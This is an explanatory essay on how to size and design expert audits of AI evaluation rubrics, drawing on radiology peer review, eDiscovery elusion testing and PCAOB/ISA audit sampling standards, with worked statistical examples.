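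Experts could check every criterion in a smaller benchmark. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria, which would take one person about 38 hours at two minutes each. They could start with the 104 clinical criteria for which a model found no supporting guideline, according to the analysis published in *Position*.

Two minutes per criterion may be too little. *GAPS* criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its rubrics and the medical evidence, so an auditor would first have to find a source for each criterion. At ten minutes per criterion, the audit would take about 190 hours, which is still feasible for a benchmark that many developers use.

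Checking every criterion against a guideline would not catch every error either, because a criterion can match the guideline and still be wrong for the patient in the question. *Position* argues that guidelines are fairly coarse summaries that often hide uncertainty and differences between patients, and that medical AI should learn more from what happened to real patients after treatment. For a dose or a screening age, though, the current guideline or drug label is usually the best standard available.

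### What peer review in radiology misses

Radiologists have checked samples of each other's work for decades. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs RADPEER, a widely used US program for this. When a radiologist reads a new scan and the patient has earlier images of the same part of the body, the radiologist scores the accuracy of the earlier report. This adds little work because radiologists often look at earlier images anyway.

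The convenience affects which reports get a second look. If a patient never comes back for another scan, the first report cannot enter the sample, even if it missed a tumour. A rubric audit would have the same gap if experts checked only the criteria they happened to come across while grading answers.

The Radiology Business article *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes Jason Itri and colleagues' study of ten radiologists in an abdominal imaging department. The study compared a year of random reviews, modelled on RADPEER, with a year in which radiologists submitted cases they knew contained errors.

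| | Random review | Submitted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Nearly 1,700 | 190 |
| Minor errors | 44 | 60 |
| Significant errors | 0 | 94 |
| Major errors | 0 | 36 |

By the rule of three, the random reviews imply that the rate of significant or major errors is at most about 0.18%. The 130 such errors in the other column are consistent with that limit only if the department read enough scans. If it read 100,000 a year, 130 errors would be 0.13%, and a random sample of 1,700 would miss them all about 11% of the time. If it read 40,000, the rate would be 0.33% and the sample would miss them all only 0.4% of the time. In that case, reviewers probably missed serious errors or did not record them.

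The submitted cases can't provide an error rate, because radiologists chose them for their errors. They were much more useful for learning why errors happen, which was the purpose of the department's conference about them. A rubric developer could similarly ask graders, clinicians and users to report any criterion that looks wrong.

Outside reviewers seem to find more errors than colleagues do. According to *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013), reviews by the American Medical Foundation found significant errors in 3% to 4% of scans, up to ten times the rate that internal reviews using RADPEER reported. The foundation carries out external reviews, so it had an interest in this result, and the departments it reviewed may not have been typical.

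If the whole difference came from errors that colleagues missed or chose not to record, internal review would have a sensitivity of about 10%. At that sensitivity, a clean sample of 299 would put the upper bound at 10% instead of 1%. A developer whose own staff audit its rubrics should therefore have outside experts recheck some of the criteria the staff passed.

Radiologists also disagree about how serious an error is. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists scored the same cases on the RADPEER scale after reading a description of each alleged error. Their kappa was 0.11, rising only to 0.20 when the scale was reduced to whether a case needed further review. In 20 cases, the specialists did not agree that there had been an error. Auditors may therefore produce inconsistent counts even when each is shown the same possible fault, unless the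 severity scale has clear examples.

Radiology is moving towards learning from known errors. The ACR requires an accredited peer-learning program to minimise blame and find its cases through routine work, conferences and incident reports rather than random selection. It has also announced a replacement for RADPEER, RADPEER QI, that combines peer review with peer learning. This change suits hospitals that want fewer errors, but they can't work out how many errors they make from a program that only collects known ones.

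### Overruled cases and other legal faults

A legal rubric can be wrong because it relies on an overruled case. In 1984, the US Supreme Court held in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. A model trained on 40 years of judgments applying the old rule could easily write a criterion that requires answers to follow it.

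But an auditor can't reject every criterion that mentions *Chevron*. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said it was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions. A criterion about one of those decisions may still be correct. The auditor has to know how the criterion uses *Chevron*, as well as the date and jurisdiction of the question.

Lawyers check the status of a case with a citator, a database that lists later decisions that followed, limited or overruled it. A program could run every citation in a collection of rubrics through a citator and flag cases that have been overruled or have no entry. A case with no entry might be invented or just too recent. Lawyers would still have to read the real cases in the audit sample, because a citator can't establish that a case supports the rule in the criterion.

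None of the legal studies described here counts how often rubrics cite overruled or invented cases. The closest figure is the share of generated legal criteria that experts wanted to change. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, or "Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation". A model reads an expert's answer to a legal question and extracts the requirements that another answer should meet. A grader then measures recall, the share of the required points that an answer covers, and precision, which reflects how much of what the answer says is accurate and relevant. An answer that covers four of five required points but adds several wrong ones would have high recall and low precision.

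Experts revised 11.95% of the criteria, which Yu and colleagues present as low enough to show that the method can work on a large scale. But if the revisions were spread evenly and independently, a rubric with 12 such criteria would have a 78% chance of containing at least one that needed work. A law firm that skipped the review to save money would therefore use many rubrics that an expert would have changed.

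The 11.95% is not an error rate, because an expert might revise a true criterion to make it clearer, or overlook an error that came from the original answer.

DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with experts' judgments, compared with 0.35 for a model that gave each answer a single mark and 0.12 for older measures based on matching words. According to *Thomson* (2026), a later paper by DeCE's developers, the judgments came from four legal experts with at least ten years' experience. The comparison is good evidence for breaking an evaluation into criteria, but weaker evidence that each criterion is right, because the correlation can stay high even when a few criteria are faulty.

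Some legal projects reduce the checking by using one rubric for many cases. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) has a rubric for summaries of lawsuits that experts designed and that took more than ten hours to create. Its 26 items, such as the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the claimant wants, apply to all 100 cases in the test. GPT-4o then fills in the expected content for each case from a human-written summary.

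This divides the audit into two parts. Experts can check all 26 general items very carefully, because a fault in one would affect all 100 cases, and then sample the roughly 2,600 entries that the model filled in. Ruan and colleagues report that these entries were more than 90% faithful to the human summaries and covered more than 90% of their content. If 95% were faithful, about 130 entries would be wrong.

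### The elusion test

Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate what a document search has missed. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands of emails and files. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers review those at the top and discard the rest. They then read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

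Suppose lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 500,000 others. They read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find three relevant ones. The elusion rate is 0.2%, which suggests that the discard pile contains 1,000 relevant documents. The search would then have found 4,000 of 5,000, a recall of 80%.

At 95% confidence, three relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 are compatible with anywhere from about 200 to 2,900 in the whole pile, so recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. The uncertainty is even larger when lawyers have to estimate the number of relevant documents in both piles from samples, because the 4,000 is then also an estimate. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines intervals for such cases.

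A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the lawyers had found no relevant documents in the sample of 1,500, the upper bound on the elusion rate would be 0.2%, or about 1,000 missed documents. Recall would then be at least about 80% if the search had already found 4,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as 29% if it had found only 400.

Some lawyers came to treat 2,399 documents as a standard sample size because a sample that large gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation on the number 2399". Under one rule, lawyers stop after reviewing 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document they have found. If they have found 4,000 relevant documents, they stop at 7,199, regardless of how many other relevant documents might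 remain.

The 2-point margin is misleading here because it applies to the worst case, in which half of all documents are relevant. Two percentage points of 500,000 documents is 10,000, far more than the 4,000 the lawyers found. If the true elusion rate were 0.2%, a sample of 2,399 would contain about five relevant documents, and the interval would run from roughly 340 to 2,400 relevant documents in the whole pile. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that stating the size of the random sample would be clearer than advertising a margin of error, and the same advice suits a rubric audit.

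A developer who uses a model to screen criteria can apply the same test. Suppose the model flags 600 of 10,000 criteria, and experts confirm that 300 of those are faulty. The experts then check a random 500 of the other 9,400 and find two more faults. This suggests that the model missed about 38 faults and found 89% of the total. But the upper limit for missed faults is about 135, so the model may have found as few as 69%. Without the sample of unflagged criteria, the developer would know only that half of the flags were correct.

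What the search missed also matters. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) estimates the chance that the missed documents include a topic that appears in none of the documents the lawyers found, and concludes that this chance depends mainly on recall. If software misses each relevant document independently with a 20% chance, it will miss all five documents on a topic about once in 3,000 times. But if all five use the same code name, the software might miss them together. Similarly, a screening model that finds 90% of faults overall might miss every criterion based on an overruled case.

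In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a discovery response must have made a reasonable inquiry but need not have found every document. That standard suits a dispute in which one more email would rarely change the outcome. It is less suitable for a rubric that gives the wrong deadline for appeals, because everyone who relies on that deadline could lose the right to appeal.

### Restated figures and accounting conventions

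Financial rubrics can be wrong even when every number comes from an official filing. Suppose a company reports revenue of $500 million for 2024 and then sells a division. In its next annual report, it restates the 2024 figure as $480 million to exclude the division and reports $504 million for 2025. Revenue from the remaining business grew by 5%. A model that takes the 2024 figure from the old report and the 2025 figure from the new one will calculate growth of 0.8% and could put that in the rubric.

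An auditor who opens the old report will find the $500 million and might approve the criterion. The right figure also depends on the cutoff date, since only the $500 million was available before the new report appeared. For a question about growth, the auditor needs to check that the figures for both years come from the same report or use the same basis.

Companies also define their years differently. Nvidia's financial year 2025 ended in January 2025, so almost all of it fell in 2024. If a question asks about sales in 2025 and the criterion uses Nvidia's figure for financial year 2025, that figure covers a period nearly a year too early. A program can catch many of these errors if the rubric records the exact dates, source and accounting basis for each figure, as FinAutoRubric's rules encourage. Experts can then spend more time checking whether the method suits the question.

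### How financial auditors decide what to check

Financial auditors have sampled accounts for decades and have detailed rules for it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all of the items in an account or class of transactions. Many other countries use versions of an international standard, ISA 530.

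Auditors can use sampling to test a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. Each unapproved payment is a deviation. Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations at which they would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor will rely heavily on the control, and 10% or more if other tests provide some of the evidence.

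An example in the standard closely matches the calculation for a clean sample of criteria. If the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, the risk may be too high, since two in 60 would give an upper bound of about 10%.

The auditor also has to consider the expected rate of deviations. A test that allows no deviations needs the smallest sample, but a control that works fairly well will often fail it by chance. The table uses a tolerable rate of 5%, 95% confidence, and an assumed 1% of payments without approval.

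| Payments checked | Deviations allowed | Chance that the control passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

A rubric developer who expects 1% of criteria to be faulty should therefore plan for about 180 checks rather than 59. With 59 checks, a rubric with that error rate has a 45% chance of failing the audit, even though 1% is well below the 5% limit.

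Several of the PCAOB's other rules would improve a rubric audit.

Auditors should check every item for which they can't justify the risk of missing an error, rather than rely on a sample. In a rubric collection, those items would include doses, legal deadlines and criteria that appear in hundreds of rubrics.

**A sample of recorded items can't reveal missing ones.** An auditor looking for unpaid bills that a company left out of its accounts won't find them by sampling the bills it recorded. The auditor might instead look at payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether the related bills belonged in that year's accounts. Similarly, an expert who samples a rubric's criteria won't find the ones it lacks. The expert could instead draw warnings from a drug label or rules from a statute and check whether the relevant rubrics include them.

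**Unverifiable items usually count as deviations.** If the paperwork for a payment is missing and the auditor can't check for approval another way, the auditor should normally treat the payment as unapproved. A rubric criterion whose source no longer exists should likewise count as faulty until someone finds another source. Dropping it from the sample would make the error rate look lower.

**The cause of an error matters as well as the number of errors.** An auditor who discovers fraud has to reconsider far more than one who discovers a careless mistake. If an expert finds an invented court case in a rubric, the developer should check every citation from the same generator, even if the error rate is below the limit.

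ISA 530 also restricts when an error can be dismissed as a one-off. The Irish text, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the rest. A developer who blames a wrong dose on one corrupted file would therefore have to show that the corruption affected only that file. Until then, one wrong dose in a sample of 300 criteria gives an estimated error rate of about one in 300 for the full set.

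### Monetary-unit sampling

Auditors often care more about the amount of money that is wrong than about the number of wrong entries. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats each dollar as an item, draws a sample of dollars and examines the invoices that contain them. Rubric audits that sample criteria in proportion to their points use the same idea.

Suppose a company has recorded $3 million in invoices, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $150,000, or 5%. The auditor needs a sample of 60 dollars, so they pick a random starting point and take every 50,000th dollar. An invoice for $50,000 or more will be in the sample, while one for $5,000 has a 10% chance.

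If the auditor finds no errors, the upper bound for the overstatement is about 3 × $50,000, or $150,000, which is just acceptable. If one of the chosen invoices is for $5,000 but should be for $4,000, it is overstated by 20%. The auditor assumes that the $50,000 it represents is overstated by the same proportion, which gives a best estimate of $10,000 for the overstatement in the whole $3 million. A standard method adds 1.75 × 20% × $50,000, or $17,500, to the upper bound, raising it to $167,500. The auditor can no longer conclude that the overstatement is within the limit and has to do more work.

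Unlike a simple error rate, the calculation accounts for how wrong each item is. A rubric auditor could use it for weights. If a criterion is worth 10 points and experts think it should be worth 8, it is 20% overstated, while a criterion that rewards a false statement is 100% overstated.

Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding amounts that are too low. An invoice listed at $500 instead of $50,000 has only a 1% chance of being sampled. Sampling rubric criteria in proportion to their points is likewise poor at finding an important warning that was given too few points.

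### Why auditors offer only reasonable assurance

An auditor's report on a company's accounts offers reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty. One reason for the remaining uncertainty is sampling risk, the chance that the sample differs from the rest of the accounts. The PCAOB justifies accepting this risk by weighing the time and cost of checking everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If these factors don't justify any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine every item.

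Even that wouldn't give certainty, because an auditor can see an error without recognising it or use a procedure that can't reveal it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and says good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That seems optimistic for rubrics, given how often experts disagree about them.

A financial audit also relies on much more than the sample. An appendix to AS 2315 expresses the overall risk as a product:

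audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical procedures risk × test of details risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. The next two terms are the chance that the company's own controls miss it and the chance that the auditor's broader comparisons, such as looking for unusual changes from last year, also miss it. The last term is the chance that the detailed checks miss it.

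Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% overall risk of missing a serious error and assumes that one is certain to arise. If the company's controls would miss it half the time and the broader comparisons 30% of the time, the detailed checks can miss it 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, of the time. To rule out a 5% error rate with a 33% risk of being wrong, the auditor needs 22 clean items, instead of the 59 needed with a 5% risk.

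A rubric developer might use the same reasoning to justify a small audit. If a reviewer model misses half of all faults and a program that reopens the sources misses 30%, the two together miss 15%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the reviewer misses every fault that the program misses, together they miss 30%, and experts need 35 clean checks instead of 22. The developer would therefore have to measure how many faults both miss.

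The PCAOB says its formula shows general relationships and does not include every factor. It also warns that risk levels used for sampling in other fields may not suit financial audits, because an audit combines many related tests. Rubric developers should be just as cautious about borrowing auditors' numbers. A sample of 60 may be enough for an accountant who also inspects contracts, writes to the company's bank and questions its managers, but it is weak evidence on its own.

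### What the professional standards require

Neither financial standard sets a fixed percentage of items to check. The UK version of ISA 530, published by the country's audit regulator, the FRC, requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level. The PCAOB likewise leaves the size to the auditor's judgment. It allows nonstatistical sampling, but says a nonstatistical sample should normally be at least as large as an efficient statistical one. Like the sampling formulas, it treats population size as almost irrelevant unless the population is very small.

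In radiology, the ACR requires every facility it accredits to take part in a program for checking physicians' work. A facility can meet this requirement with RADPEER, another product or a process it designs itself.

These requirements cover company accounts and medical imaging, and none sets a sampling rate for checking AI rubrics or evaluations. A developer can borrow their methods but can't cite them as authority for a particular rate.
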